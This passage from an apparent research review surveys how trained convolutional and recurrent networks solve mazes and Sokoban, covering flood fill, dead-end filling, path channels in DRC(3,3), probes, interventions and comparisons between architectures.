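The fully connected network reached 71% accuracy on its training mazes but 14% on new ones, as one would expect if it needed far more examples. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because each of its blocks squeezed the whole maze through 256 numbers. The graph network is more informative, because it was local and still did not solve mazes well. It passed messages only between open squares, but it treated all neighbours alike, so it could not tell left from right. The mazes were also easy, with paths averaging about nine squares.

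### Easily found by gradient descent

*Computational Separation Between Convolutional and Fully-Connected Networks* (2020) proves that a convolutional network can efficiently learn, by gradient descent, a class of tasks that is hard for a fully connected network of reasonable size, and it attributes the difference to locality. But step 2 also needs training to find the right local rule among all those a kernel could express, and training can fail to find even a tiny rule.

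Conway's Game of Life is an example. Each cell on a grid is alive or dead. A cell will be alive at the next step if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive now, or if it is alive now and exactly two of them are. Springer and Kenyon (2020), in *It's Hard For Neural Networks to Learn the Game of Life*, wrote this rule by hand as a convolutional network with 25 weights. They trained 64 randomly initialized networks of the same shape on a million examples each, and three learned the rule. Networks had to be at least three times as wide to succeed more than half the time. When the task was to predict two or more steps ahead, no minimal network succeeded.

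The obstacle was the function applied to each total. Springer and Kenyon used the common ReLU function, which replaces negative totals with 0. Ahmed and Davis (2026), in *It's Much Easier for Neural Networks to Learn Game of Life Dynamics*, kept the 25 weights and the 3×3 kernels and changed only this function. Networks with ReLU failed in all 16 runs, while those that squared the total succeeded in 94% of runs. A version with a learnable quadratic function and 34 adjustable numbers succeeded in all 128 runs. All the networks were equally local, and the ReLU and squaring networks had the same number of weights, so neither locality nor the number of weights can explain why squaring made the rule easier to learn.

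Flood fill is probably easier than Life. A square needs at least one reached neighbour, so a simple threshold is enough, whereas Life needs a response that rises and then falls as the number of living neighbours grows. The path readout is more like Life, because it depends on an age difference of exactly one.

Training was also unreliable in the maze experiments. Pang and Werbos had to train through all 20 iterations, which takes more computation, because the popular shortcut of training only on the last iteration failed. Even then, they ran into oscillation and poor local solutions, and they tried several starting weights by hand. *Gated Path Planning Networks* (2018) reports similar instability in value iteration networks, which write a standard planning algorithm as repeated convolution and maximum operations. It finds that a gated design that builds in less of the algorithm learns faster.

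Earle and colleagues compared 64-layer networks that used the same weights in every layer with networks whose layers each had their own. For each type, they report the mean and spread of five runs at each of four widths. These figures are consistent with each run solving either nearly every maze or none. If so, 14 of 20 runs succeeded with shared weights and 17 of 20 without, so sharing weights across layers did not make success more likely. It did allow much smaller networks. The best average accuracy on 32×32 mazes was 89%, from a shared network with 22,464 weights, compared with 82% for the best unshared network, which had 5.5 million.

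Urbanovská and Komenda, in *Explainability Insights to Cellular Simultaneous Recurrent Neural Networks for Classical Planning*, used descendants of the Pang–Werbos network to guide a search on Rush Hour, a puzzle about sliding cars out of the way. Depending on how the input encoded the cars, the system solved 94% or 76% of the puzzles with separate weights for each iteration, and 80% or 78% with shared weights. The versions also differed in size and number of iterations, so this is weak evidence either way.

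Standard training does not minimize description length, which weakens one possible defense of step 2, that training generally favors short solutions. Description length is the number of bits needed to write down a network plus the number needed to record the training data with the network's help. Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, started with small recurrent networks that solved simple language tasks perfectly, such as producing a run of a's followed by equally many b's. Gradient descent moved the weights away from the perfect solution and made test results worse, with or without the usual penalties on large weights.

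In an evolutionary search on the task with a's and b's, the perfect network took 139 bits to describe. The search stayed at 139 bits when it minimized description length, but with a standard penalty on squared weights it ended at 600 bits, with a test error 11% above the optimum. *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* (Lan, Chemla and Katzir, 2024) had found that the correct solution to one such task is not even an optimum of the usual training objectives. Maze networks may behave differently from networks trained on these language tasks, but the results mean we can't infer that training will find flood fill just because flood fill is short.

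Under some conditions, training finds a compact path algorithm. *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths* (2025) proves that a graph network must implement Bellman–Ford exactly if it minimizes the error on a particular small set of problems plus a penalty that favours sparse weights. In the paper's experiments, gradient descent found such solutions. *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?* (2026) gives a related guarantee with a penalty that suits gradient descent, but for a network with exactly as many layers as the algorithm has steps. The closely related networks in these studies take a minimum over neighbours by design, so much of the algorithm is in place before training.

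Even then, the network may not learn the algorithm first. *MINAR* (2026), which isolates the weights responsible for a computation, reports that the Bellman–Ford weights in one such network began to generalize later than the network as a whole. Etcheverry and colleagues found that their cellular automata generalized to harder problems only if training reused earlier states of the grid and randomly disturbed them.

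### Few iterations

Local updates are slow to run because, although each iteration takes little arithmetic, many must run one after another. Etcheverry and colleagues' automaton needed 13,000 iterations for the 201×201 mazes, partly because each cell skips some updates at random. On 30×30 mazes, a version of the automaton with about 41,000 weights took 200 iterations, while a model with connections across the whole maze took 16. That version still used about 250 times less arithmetic in total and was slightly more accurate, at 87% against 84%.

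A network can move information across the grid in fewer iterations without adding weights to its kernel. *2D Spatial Reasoning with Adaptive Neural Cellular Automata* (Spitznagel and Keuper, 2026) describes "dilated" kernels, which read nine squares spread over a wider area instead of nine adjacent ones. An adaptive version of the method also learns where each square should read from, depending on the input. So having few weights does not by itself favour adjacent squares. In a maze, adjacent squares have an advantage because the inputs to a kernel that skips squares do not show whether there is a wall in between.

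Matlock, Datta and colleagues (2018), in *Deep learning long-range information in undirected graphs with wave networks*, changed the order of the updates. Their network starts at a central node and updates the others in breadth-first order, so each update can use the results of earlier ones and information crosses the whole graph in one pass. It learned to label paths in random trees perfectly with 1,641 weights, while a local graph network with 2,576 weights and ten passes could not fit even its training data. The local network may have had too few passes for information to get from one end of a path to the other, since paths in a winding tree can be much longer than ten steps, so its failure does not clearly show that local updates are hard to learn.

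The DRC also has few iterations to work with, as it applies only nine recurrent layers before its first move. A bad early push can make a level unsolvable. Training should therefore favour updates that extend a plan by several squares at a time, where the kernels allow it, over updates that add one square.

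## What do trained maze and Sokoban networks compute beyond spreading?

A small repeated kernel can run many different algorithms, so knowing that a network has such a kernel isn't enough to tell which algorithm it has learned. Earle and colleagues, for example, set weights by hand for both breadth-first and depth-first search. Trained networks also use different algorithms. The most closely studied maze solver appears to erase wrong turns instead of searching outwards from the start. In Sokoban, DRC(3,3) builds routes for its boxes and cuts back those that run into walls, while the other routes compete.

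### Filling dead ends

A dead end is an open square with only one open neighbour. Unless it is the start or the goal, it cannot be on the route, because anything that enters it has to leave the way it came. Dead-end filling removes all such squares at once. Their neighbours may then become dead ends, so the method repeats this step until nothing changes. In a maze without loops, only the route remains.

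This rule fits into the same kind of kernel as flood fill. Let o be a channel with 1 on every square still in play, which at first means every open square, and let e be a channel with 1 on the two endpoints. With the same clip function as before, each update is

o′(x, y) = clip( 4·o(x, y) + o(x−1, y) + o(x+1, y) + o(x, y−1) + o(x, y+1) + 2·e(x, y) − 5 ).

A square in play with two neighbours in play totals 1 and stays in play. With only one such neighbour, it totals 0 and drops out, unless it is an endpoint, where the extra 2 keeps it in play. Walls and removed squares receive at most 4 from their neighbours, so they stay at 0. This rule needs six non-zero weights, as flood fill did, plus a constant. Here is o after 0, 1, 2 and 4 updates on the maze from the previous section.

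```
maze         0            1            2            4
S . # . .    1 1 # 1 1    1 1 # 1 0    1 1 # 0 0    1 1 # 0 0
# . # . #    # 1 # 1 #    # 1 # 1 #    # 1 # 1 #    # 1 # 0 #
. . . . .    1 1 1 1 1    1 1 1 1 1    1 1 1 1 1    0 1 1 1 1
. # # # .    1 # # # 1    1 # # # 1    1 # # # 1    0 # # # 1
. . # G .    1 1 # 1 1    1 0 # 1 1    0 0 # 1 1    0 0 # 1 1
```

Dead-end filling completes the route after four updates. Flood fill took nine updates to get from S to G and another nine to trace the route back. The number of updates dead-end filling needs depends on the deepest side branch, here four squares, not on the route's length. Flood fill would need fewer updates if the route were short and a side branch very long.

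The network described in the first section, which used Bansal and colleagues' design and ran on a 33×33 maze, appears to use a version of this method. Negative marks spread from dead ends, and positive marks spread from the two endpoints. Spreading pauses at a junction until marks have arrived from every branch but one. If they are all negative, the junction turns negative and the mark continues into the last branch. If one is positive, the junction turns positive and the route extends to include it. In a maze without loops, the pause always ends. This description is based on one network's output on one maze, so on its own it is only a plausible reading.

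Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues briefly report something similar in *Understanding mesa optimization using toy models*. They found that a recurrent convolutional network trained on maze images seems to work by "back-filling", discarding at each step every place with only one remaining neighbour, except the start and the goal.

The six-weight rule is only a sketch of such a network. Under the rule, a removed square never returns, so a mistake would be permanent. After 50 passes, Bansal and colleagues replaced a network's internal state with the state from a different maze, but kept the original maze as input. The network still solved nearly all of the 13×13 test mazes. It also corrected its answer within a few passes when they moved the end of the maze two steps closer to the start. A trained network can therefore restore squares as well as remove them, as long as it receives the maze again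 at every pass.

### Why the training mazes allow it

The training mazes contain no loops, so exactly one route connects any two squares. The network can therefore solve a maze by removing every dead-end path, without comparing routes or measuring their length.

The method fails on mazes with loops. If the wall square directly above the dead end in the bottom row of the example maze were opened, it would join the left-hand branch to itself in a ring. Every square in the ring would have at least two open neighbours, so none would ever count as a dead end. The final grid would show the correct route with five extra squares attached. Flood fill would still solve this maze, because the ring doesn't change which square the flood reaches first along the route.

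The way Bansal and colleagues score their networks also rewards speed. In each training step, the network makes n passes, with n drawn at random from 0 to 29. It then continues from the resulting state for k more passes, with k drawn from 1 to 30 − n, and training compares its answer at that point with the correct one. The total error is

(1 − α) · (error after 30 passes) + α · (error after n + k passes).

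A method that finishes early does better on the second term than one that needs all 30 passes. Partial answers also reduce the error, because it is averaged over pixels. Dead-end filling improves its answer with every square it removes, whereas a flood fill that traces the route afterwards produces no part of the route until the flood reaches the goal.

But this pressure towards speed was weak. Bansal and colleagues got their best maze results with α = 0.01, and only about 7% of the random runs stopped within ten passes. On 13×13 mazes, networks needed an average of 22.1 passes when trained with the random term and 23.5 when trained without it. The random scoring is compatible with a fast method like dead-end filling, but the absence of loops in the mazes probably matters more. In a preliminary attempt to penalize running time directly, the networks solved 93.8% of 33×33 mazes but none of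 the 59×59 ones, so stronger pressure towards speed can produce a method that scales worse.

### Mazes that differ in more than size

Larger mazes are a limited test of which algorithm a network has learned, because flood fill and dead-end filling both solve them. In *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, Knutson and colleagues added loops to the mazes and let the start have more than one open neighbour, neither of which occurred in earlier training or test mazes. They tested Bansal and colleagues' published network and an "implicit" network, whose answer comes from a state that further updates leave unchanged.

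On larger mazes of the usual kind, Bansal and colleagues' network solved every test maze up to 99×99 when it had 3,000 passes. On mazes with loops, its accuracy fell quickly, and passes beyond the first 30 did not help. Its wrong answers left the loops in the output, as dead-end filling would. Knutson and colleagues then ran an ordinary dead-end-filling program on 143,000 mazes of various sizes and with various numbers of loops. The network's output matched the program's on 98.8% of them, wrong answers included. This is much stronger evidence of dead-end filling than the plots, since a network that used another method would be unlikely to make the same errors.

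The other change, giving the start several open neighbours, is evidence against dead-end filling. That algorithm would work just as well, but the network's accuracy on 9×9 mazes fell from 100% to 72%, and it did worse the more neighbours the start had. Some wrong answers missed by a pixel or two, others lacked large parts of the route, and the researchers found no pattern in them. One possible explanation is that no side branch met the route at the start during training, so the network never had to learn to handle one there. Whatever the cause, the network approximates dead-end filling only under its training conditions.

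Knutson and colleagues also retrained the same architecture on 9×9 mazes with loops. When they opened each remaining wall between neighbouring cells with a probability of 0.01, roughly one training maze in seven had a loop, and overall accuracy rose sharply. As they added more loops, though, the networks extrapolated less well to larger mazes, and the researchers could no longer match their behaviour to any known algorithm. Since the kernels and the recurrence stayed the same, the change must come from the training data.

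The method a network learns also depends on details of its design and training. An implicit network trained only on loop-free mazes handled loops better than the other networks. In one published example, it drew a valid route of length 11 where the shortest had length 8. Dead-end filling would have left the whole loop in place instead.

### Erasing without convolution, spreading outwards with it

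If networks learn to erase wrong branches because the mazes have no loops, networks without convolution should learn to do it too, and Matlock and colleagues found one that did. Their wave network has a built-in sweep out from the centre of the maze image and back, which goes straight through the walls and has the same shape for every maze. One version reuses its weights at every pass and makes (N + 1)/2 passes for an N×N image. After training, this version first marks too much of the maze as part of the route, and then each pass erases more of the wrong branches until only the route is left. It has 1,661 weights, and it also solved mazes from a different random generator.

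The network need not erase one square at a time from the tips of dead ends, because a single sweep can carry information across the whole image. The published example also does not establish that the network follows dead-end filling exactly. But it shows that a network can learn to erase without any convolution, and that a moving front can be entirely separate from the method that solves the maze.

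*Computing a human-like reaction time metric from stable recurrent vision models* (2023) describes a convolutional recurrent network that judges whether two marked points in a maze are connected. The paper reports that activity spreads gradually along the segments containing the points, more like flood fill than erasing. The network answered 99% of the mazes correctly, and its uncertainty lasted longer when the path between the points was longer, with a correlation of 0.84. The task required only a yes or no answer, so it didn't require clearing away side branches.

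A plot of when each square settles cannot show which of these methods a network uses. *NeuralSolver* (Esteves, Vasco and Melo, 2024) trained a convolutional LSTM to choose the first step through a maze and plotted how far its internal state was from its final value at each pass. More and more squares reached their final values over time. In the paper's example, the choice of step remained uncertain until the tenth pass, when the area around the agent had settled. Identifying the method requires either errors that distinguish the methods, as with the loops, or an analysis of the weights.

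### Path channels in DRC(3,3)

Sokoban needs a different method. Dead-end filling would remove very little of its open floor, because every square in an open two-by-two block has at least two open neighbours. The agent also has to move four boxes across the same floor, and the order of the pushes can matter.

The weight analysis by Taufeeque and colleagues gives the most detailed account of how DRC(3,3) deals with this. Twenty of the network's 96 channels represent future pushes, each channel covering one direction. A high value at a square in a "right" channel means the agent will push a box right from that square. Ten more channels do the same for the agent's own movements, and 29 combine several directions. The researchers call these 59 the path channels. Of the other 37, eight represent the next move, eight mostly mark targets, boxes or the agent, and 21 have no clear meaning.

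To test whether the network relies on the path channels as memory, the researchers set the stored values of a group of channels to zero and let the network recompute them from a single observation. The channels could still respond to the board, but they could not carry a plan from one move to the next. Clearing all 59 path channels cut the solve rate on medium-difficulty levels by 57.6%, while clearing the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. To control for group size, the researchers also cleared random sets of 37 path channels, which still cut the solve rate by 41.3%. The drop therefore comes mostly from what the path channels store. Clearing the other channels also had some effect, so the division between the two groups is not exact.

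In another test, researchers rewrote the box channels to represent a different move, and the agent made that move in 86.3% of cases. Rewriting the agent channels worked in only 53.2% of cases, partly because these channels affect behaviour only when the agent is not pushing a box.

### How a route grows

If one leaves out the LSTM's gates and treats the several channels for each direction as one, the update for pushes to the right looks roughly like this:

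R′(x, y) = g( a·R(x−1, y) + b·R(x+1, y) + T(x, y) − B(x, y) − c·[ U(x, y) + D(x, y) + L(x, y) ] ).

R, U, D and L are the activities for pushes to the right, up, down and left. The weight a extends a route forwards from a box, and b extends one backwards from a target. T adds routes that turn a corner, B reduces activity at walls and other stopping points, and c makes the four directions compete.

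The term with a reflects a rule of the game. When the agent pushes a box right, the box moves one square right, and the agent may then push it right again. The architecture's only hard constraint is that activity can spread at most one square per layer. It also favours using the same few weights for every square, because the kernel is shared. A kernel can carry activity in any direction, so training had to match each channel's kernel to the way boxes move. The same holds for the agent's channels. One of them copies the plan for pushing a box down, shifted up by one square, because the agent has to stand above a box to push it down.

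The network also learns a way to extend its plan by several squares in a single move. Multiple channels in different layers represent the same direction, so one layer can extend a route and pass it to the next, which extends it again.

The kernels that extend a route straight ahead have larger weights than those that turn it, so routes tend to go straight until something blocks them. A convolution can turn a route as easily as extend it straight ahead, so this preference comes from training.

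### Stopping and pruning

On their own, the extension kernels would extend a route past its destination. In one example, the kernels for a finished route to the right also add activity at the box and target squares. The encoder and the target channels subtract about as much at those squares, which stops the route. Walls have a similar effect. As with flood fill, the network had to learn the negative weights during training.

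Pruning requires almost nothing beyond the other parts. A kernel multiplies its input, so weights that carry positive activity to the next square also carry negative activity there. The DRC's internal values can be negative, since they are products of two numbers between −1 and 1. Once a network has extension kernels in both directions and negative values at walls, a wall at the end of a route will tend to weaken the route behind it. In that sense the architecture favours pruning, but only after training has produced those kernels and negative values.

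Taufeeque and colleagues followed this process on a 20×20 level. A route grows backwards from the target and reaches a junction where it could go straight or turn. It goes straight because the straight kernel is stronger, then turns later and hits a wall. Activity at the wall becomes strongly negative and travels back along the route. This weakens the straight branch at the junction, so the other branch replaces it and eventually joins the route growing from the box. When the researchers made the values near the wall positive, the bad branch remained and the plan went through the wall.

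They then repeated the intervention in cases from 512 levels. In each case, activity at one square of a plan had dropped by more than half in one step, just after a neighbouring square had turned negative. Making the neighbour positive prevented the drop in 85.1% of cases for channels that hold distant moves and 48.9% for channels that hold imminent ones. The researchers attribute the lower figure to other uses of negative values in the imminent-move channels, such as competition between directions. The test shows that negative activity causes the drop in these cases, but the cases were chosen because they already looked like pruning, so it doesn't measure how many abandoned plans end this way.

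Textbook backtracking keeps a list of squares to return to, as Earle and colleagues' depth-first search does, but no one has found such a list in the DRC. At the junction, the same local rule for extending the route continues to apply in every direction, so the rejected branch grows as soon as the stronger branch stops suppressing it.

The balance between extending and pruning depends on the size of the weights. Multiplying the recurrent kernels by 1.2 helped the network on large levels. With a factor of 1.4, on a 40×40 level, the plan got stuck in a loop that negative activity could no longer break, and activity elsewhere on the board changed chaotically from step to step.

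### Competition and later moves

A box on one square can move in only one direction next, and the negative weights between directions (c in the formula) enforce this. If "down" and "right" are both active at a square, each lowers the other, so a small initial difference soon leaves only one active. On a level with two equally good routes, one suppressed the other within the first two steps. After the researchers removed the kernels connecting the "down" and "right" channels, both routes stayed active.

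A small kernel doesn't require these weights to be negative, and early in training they were not. The researchers measured them in copies of the network saved during training. For the first 10 million steps, the weights were close to zero, with a slight tendency in the wrong direction. By 19 million steps, less than 1% of the way through training, each direction strengthened itself and weakened the others. Further training made the weights larger but kept this pattern. The competition between directions therefore came from training, unlike spreading, which needs none.

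Two boxes sometimes have to cross the same square at different times, one going right and the other going down. If every planned push competed, the earlier one would erase the later one. The network avoids this by using short-term channels, which cover roughly the next 10 steps and compete, and long-term channels, which cover about 10 to 50 steps ahead and do not. The push down is stored in a long-term channel. After the agent pushes right, the short-term "right" channel becomes inactive, and the stored push moves into the short-term "down" channel.

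Recurrence makes such storage possible, but training determined what was stored and when it was released. The trained network also made little use of the LSTM's dedicated memory. Replacing the cell state with its average value at the start of every move reduced performance by about 21%, and doing the same to the forget gate reduced it by under 3%. Replacing the layer's ordinary output with its average in the same way left the network unable to solve any level. That output is also fed back at the next tick.

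Four more copies of DRC(3,3), trained from different random starting weights, developed short- and long-term channels and the same kind of extension kernels. Most of the networks also showed the pattern of competition. An automatic procedure found between 21 and 28 box channels in each of the four. The solution is therefore not specific to one training run. But all the copies share an architecture and a game, so comparing them cannot separate the effect of the architecture from that of the game.

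### Short routes without a stored cost

DRC(3,3) usually takes the shorter of two routes, which training rewards because every step carries a small penalty. Taufeeque and colleagues found no record of each route's length or total penalty in the path channels. Activity does not become weaker on longer routes in the way that a running total would require.

The shorter route wins because it connects first. If routes grow from both ends at v squares per tick, a route of length L connects after about L/(2v) ticks. For lengths of 7 and 13, that is about 3.5/v and 6.5/v ticks. Once a route connects, its activity strengthens and competition removes the alternative, so the network never has to compare the two lengths.

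This account, unlike a stored cost, predicts that a longer route should be able to win if it gets a head start. The researchers built a level with a 13-step route on the left and a 7-step route on the right, from the same box to the same target. They wrote both routes into the network's starting state, leaving each two squares short of the target. Both routes reached the target, and the network chose the 13-step route because its activity arrived stronger. When they left the longer route three squares short and the shorter one two squares short, the network chose the 7-step route. The outcome depended on what remained to be filled in, despite the large difference in total length.

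That result comes from one level with an artificial starting state, so it shows how timing can determine the choice of route, but not how often it does in ordinary play. The network may also represent path length for other purposes. It estimates future reward, which should depend on the number of steps left, and the researchers think it probably does this by counting active squares in the path channels. They claim that this count does not determine which route the network chooses.

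Breadth-first search also uses the order of arrival to find short routes, and it guarantees the shortest one because its frontier advances equally fast in every direction. The DRC does not guarantee the shortest route. Its straight kernels are stronger than its turning ones, so a straight route could beat a slightly shorter one with many corners. Its competition weights also differ slightly between directions, which breaks some ties.

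The architecture thus favours a preference for short routes but doesn't force it. Any network that extends routes at a steady speed and keeps the first one to connect will tend to choose short ones, whether or not steps are penalized. Someone who saw only the agent's behaviour could easily conclude that it counts each step against a route. Taufeeque and colleagues, who call the network a mesa-optimizer, treat the preference as a harmless mismatch between the network's objective and the training reward.

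The architecture largely explains how activity moves from square to square under one shared rule, but it explains much less about what that activity computes. Similar kernels can mark a route or erase everything around it, and which they do depends on the mazes, the scoring and the game. Even in DRC(3,3), some of the computation is still unexplained. The agent sometimes saves steps by pushing one box part of the way, moving another and then returning to the first, and Taufeeque and colleagues do not know how it decides when to switch. Moving the agent by a single square can also change which plan the network chooses, for reasons unrelated to which plan is better.

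## Does the pattern come from convolution, recurrence or the task?

Researchers have tested the effect of recurrence separately, and networks without it still build plans square by square. They have also followed networks through training and found that the plans appear only as training proceeds. The effects of convolution and the task are harder to separate because most of this research pairs a local architecture with a local puzzle.

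### Recurrence in maze networks

A feed-forward network of the same depth as a recurrent one has as many steps of computation, but separate weights for each step. *The Uncanny Similarity of Recurrence and Depth* compares the two on mazes. The recurrent network repeats a block of four convolutions, as Bansal and colleagues' maze solver does, while the feed-forward network stacks separate blocks. At total depths from 8 to 44 layers, the two had almost the same accuracy on new mazes of the size they were trained on.

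Extra depth helped both recurrent and feed-forward networks. By the paper's count, eight 3×3 convolutions are enough to reach across the small mazes and 12 across the large ones, but accuracy kept rising beyond a depth of 20 on mazes of every size. Depth also helped networks with dilated kernels, which reach further per layer. On small mazes, recurrent networks with these kernels reached 75% accuracy at depth 8, 90% at depth 12 and 95% at depth 20. Feed-forward networks were within one percentage point of them at each of these depths.

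The dilated test is the better evidence that reach is not the limit, because the dilated networks cross the maze in fewer layers and still benefit from extra ones. If every kernel skips alternate pixels, no output depends on the pixels in between. In a maze drawn with one pixel per square, those would include the walls between neighbouring cells, so an accuracy of 95% implies that each square is drawn as a block of pixels. Plain kernels then need more than eight layers to cross a small maze, and some of their improvement with depth may come from reach.

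In *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021) tested whether sharing weights over time matters when mazes get larger. They trained both kinds of network on 9×9 mazes, where each solved more than 97% of new examples, and then tested them on 13×13 mazes.

| Total depth | Recurrent | Feed-forward | Recurrent, dilated | Feed-forward, dilated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12.7% | 7.9% | 33.6% | 19.7% |
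| 24 | 14.0% | 12.4% | 40.5% | 21.6% |
| 28 | 20.0% | 14.7% | 33.9% | 24.2% |
| 36 | 23.0% | 17.7% | 50.5% | 26.5% |
| 44 | 29.7% | 22.5% | – | – |

The recurrent networks did better at every depth, and they can also run for more passes at test time than in training. Networks trained with 20 passes of the block solved about half of the 13×13 mazes, and five more passes at test time raised this to above 70%. Schwarzschild and colleagues suggest that reusing a block pushes training towards weights that make progress on every pass. So sharing weights over time affects whether a method works on larger mazes, but networks can solve mazes of the size they were trained on without it.

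Accuracy does not show whether the feed-forward networks also mark out routes square by square. Finding out requires examining their internal activity, as researchers have done in Sokoban.

### Plans in networks without repeated layers

Bush and colleagues probe for future box pushes and for the direction, if any, from which the agent will next step onto each square. In both cases, the five possible answers are up, down, left, right and never. The simplest probe reads only the 32 numbers that one layer stores at that square, so it has 160 weights, 32 for each answer.

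The researchers score the probes with F1, which is high only if a probe finds most of the true cases and raises few false alarms. They average it over the five answers so that "never", by far the most common, does not dominate. In DRC(3,3), the box probe for the second layer scores 0.93 out of 1, while a probe that reads the same square of the board directly scores 0.25. Widening both probes to a 3×3 patch raises the board probe's score to 0.52, but the network probe's score only to 0.95, because the network has already stored most of the relevant information about a square's surroundings at that square.

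To see what repetition adds, Bush and colleagues also trained DRC(1,9) and DRC(9,1), which both run nine convolutional recurrent layers per move. DRC(1,9) repeats a single layer, which makes it the purest case of one small kernel applied repeatedly, while DRC(9,1) uses nine different layers. After 100 million training steps, DRC(1,9) solved 84.9% of unseen levels and DRC(9,1) solved 94.2%. Probes can read plans in both networks, and the plans improve during thinking steps. In DRC(9,1), however, plans for the boxes are clear only in layers 6 to 8, and plans for the agent's own movements are clear only in layers 8 and 9.

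Five thinking steps let DRC(1,9), which relies most on repeating one kernel, solve only 0.8% more of the medium-difficulty levels, compared with 5.3% more for DRC(9,1). This suggests that repeating one kernel is not the main source of planning. Guez and colleagues also found that repeating without stacking worked less well. When they trained on medium-difficulty levels, DRC(9,1) learned more slowly than DRC(3,3) at first but finished ahead, at 94% to 91.5%. DRC(9,1) has many more weights than DRC(1,9), which probably accounts for much of its advantage. The comparison therefore shows only that more distinct kernels can help more than repetition does, not that repetition is harmful.

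DRC(9,1) still carries its state from one move to the next, whereas a residual network (ResNet) has no recurrence and starts afresh at each move. Bush and colleagues trained a ResNet with 24 blocks, each with its own weights. Each block applies two convolutions and adds the result to its input. Probes for box pushes improve until about block 10 and then get worse, while probes for the agent's steps improve until about block 16. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network first computes how the boxes should move and then what the agent has to do to move them.

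Drawn on the board, the box plan grew from both boxes and targets over the first ten blocks, much as in the DRC. In two of the four levels shown, it was a working plan by block 10. Adding the probes' vectors to the network's activity could also change the agent's route. This worked very well at the first block, although the probes are more accurate at later blocks.

The reach of the convolutions explains little of this growth. The first four blocks contain eight convolutions, enough to connect every square of the eight-by-eight board, but the box plan keeps improving for about six more blocks. Plans can therefore build up square by square without recurrence. The residual design may partly substitute for recurrence. Because each block adds to the existing values, a channel can keep the same meaning from block to block, and blocks with different weights can continue the same computation.

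In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues found a plan in another ResNet, which had nine larger blocks. A probe that read all its layers together scored 84.5% for future box pushes. The corresponding probe for their DRC(3,3) scored 86.4%, though on harder levels. Probes on single layers improved over roughly the first four blocks and peaked at 63.9%. How far information can travel may matter more in this network, because each block has three 4×4 convolutions and it takes about three blocks to connect the whole board. The plan did not improve from move to move, because the network recomputes it from each new picture.

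This lack of memory may help explain why the ResNet did worse on harder levels, even though it had more than twice as many weights as DRC(3,3). After two billion training steps, the ResNet solved 97.9% of the ordinary test levels, close to DRC(3,3)'s 99.3%. On medium-difficulty levels, it solved 59.4%, while DRC(3,3) solved 76.6%.

### What training adds

A network's architecture doesn't change during training, so anything that appears during training can't come from the architecture alone. Bush and colleagues saved a copy of DRC(3,3) after every million steps for the first 50 million and trained new probes on each copy. They also counted how many more of 1,000 medium-difficulty levels each copy solved when given five thinking steps. The probe scores and the benefit from thinking rose over the same period, and copies gained reliably from thinking only once their plans could be decoded well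 with the probes. Taufeeque and colleagues' version of the network developed similarly, gaining most of its benefit from thinking within the first 70 million of its two billion training steps.

If the architecture alone produced these plans, they would be present from the start of training. But the early probe scores could be low even if the plans were present, because the probes predict the agent's later actions, and an agent with little training acts almost at random. No internal activity could predict such actions well. The scores therefore do not show exactly when route-like activity first appears, or how much of it an untrained network would have.

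The random controls in Bush and colleagues' interventions do not settle this either. The researchers built levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally takes the short one. A probe has a vector w of 32 numbers for each answer, and the intervention adds it to the network's stored values g at a chosen square:

g′ = g + w.

The researchers added the vector for "never" along the short route and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. With this edit in the third layer, the agent solved the level by the long route 98.8% of the time when choosing its own path and 80.6% of the time when choosing a box's path. Random vectors of similar size succeeded 27.8% and 4.1% of the time. The content of the edit therefore matters, but this comparison doesn't test a network with random weights, because the random vectors were added to a trained one.

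*The Uncanny Similarity of Recurrence and Depth* uses an untrained convolutional network as a control for how much image classifiers reuse their filters. An equivalent control for Sokoban would feed the boards from a trained agent's games to a DRC with random weights, then train probes to predict that agent's moves. The probes would then have meaningful behaviour to predict, even though the random network had learned nothing.

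Probes on such a network would probably score higher than probes on the raw board, because random kernels also mix information about the surroundings into each square. Their scores might even rise over the first few ticks, as information from more of the board reached each square. A trained network's probe scores would be evidence of learned planning only to the extent that they exceeded this baseline. Some parts of the DRC's mechanism, such as the competition between directions, clearly come from training in any case.

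### Taking convolution away

Guez and colleagues came closest to removing convolution. They trained DRC(3,3) and several other networks on Sokoban and measured how many test levels each solved.

| Network | After 20 million steps | After 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | 80% | 99% |
| ResNet | 14% | 96% |
| Ordinary convolutional network | 25% | 92% |
| Flat LSTM(3,3) | 5% | 74% |
| Value iteration network | 12% | 56% |

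The flat LSTM has three layers and three ticks, like the DRC, but it stores its state as a plain list of numbers, all connected to each other, and it did much worse. A smaller version with one layer and one tick gained nothing from extra thinking steps, whereas the DRC networks gained about 5% on medium-difficulty levels. Recurrence without convolution therefore did not produce the behaviour that suggests planning.

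However, the flat LSTM differs from the DRC in more than locality. Its encoder is still convolutional and produces 3,200 numbers, but a further layer reduces these to 200 before they reach the LSTM. The network may have done badly because it lost details of the board. A fairer comparison would keep the full grid-shaped state and remove only the restriction to neighbouring squares.

Looking for a wave in the flat LSTM would also be harder, because the values in its state do not correspond to particular squares. Researchers would have to train a separate probe for every square, each reading the entire state. If the decoded plan grew along routes on the board, the task would be the likely cause, because the recurrent layers would have no built-in connections between neighbouring squares.

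The value iteration network, with its built-in planning algorithm, has the strongest bias towards local propagation. Guez and colleagues also tested it on a 32×32 grid with obstacles, where the agent only has to walk to a goal. After one million steps, it solved 80% of these levels, compared with 30% for DRC(3,3) and 3% for an ordinary convolutional network. After ten million, the value iteration network solved 97%, DRC(3,3) 99% and the convolutional network 90%.

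A wave spreading over the board is itself a search in the navigation task, as it is in a maze. The value iteration network came last in Sokoban, even though wave propagation is built into its architecture. Guez and colleagues had to adapt it to the game with an extra encoder and a way of choosing which squares to read, and the adaptation may have been poor. Still, local propagation is evidently not enough to play Sokoban well.

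### Keeping the architecture and changing the task

The local rules of mazes and Sokoban may themselves favour local updates. One way to check is to train similar recurrent convolutional networks on other tasks, as Schwarzschild and colleagues did with strings of bits and chess puzzles.

In the bit task, the network has to report, at each position, whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. The convolutions combine each position with its neighbors on both sides, so information can travel in both directions. In the published example, however, the answers settle from the first bit to the last. This direction comes from the task, because each answer depends only on the bits up to that position.

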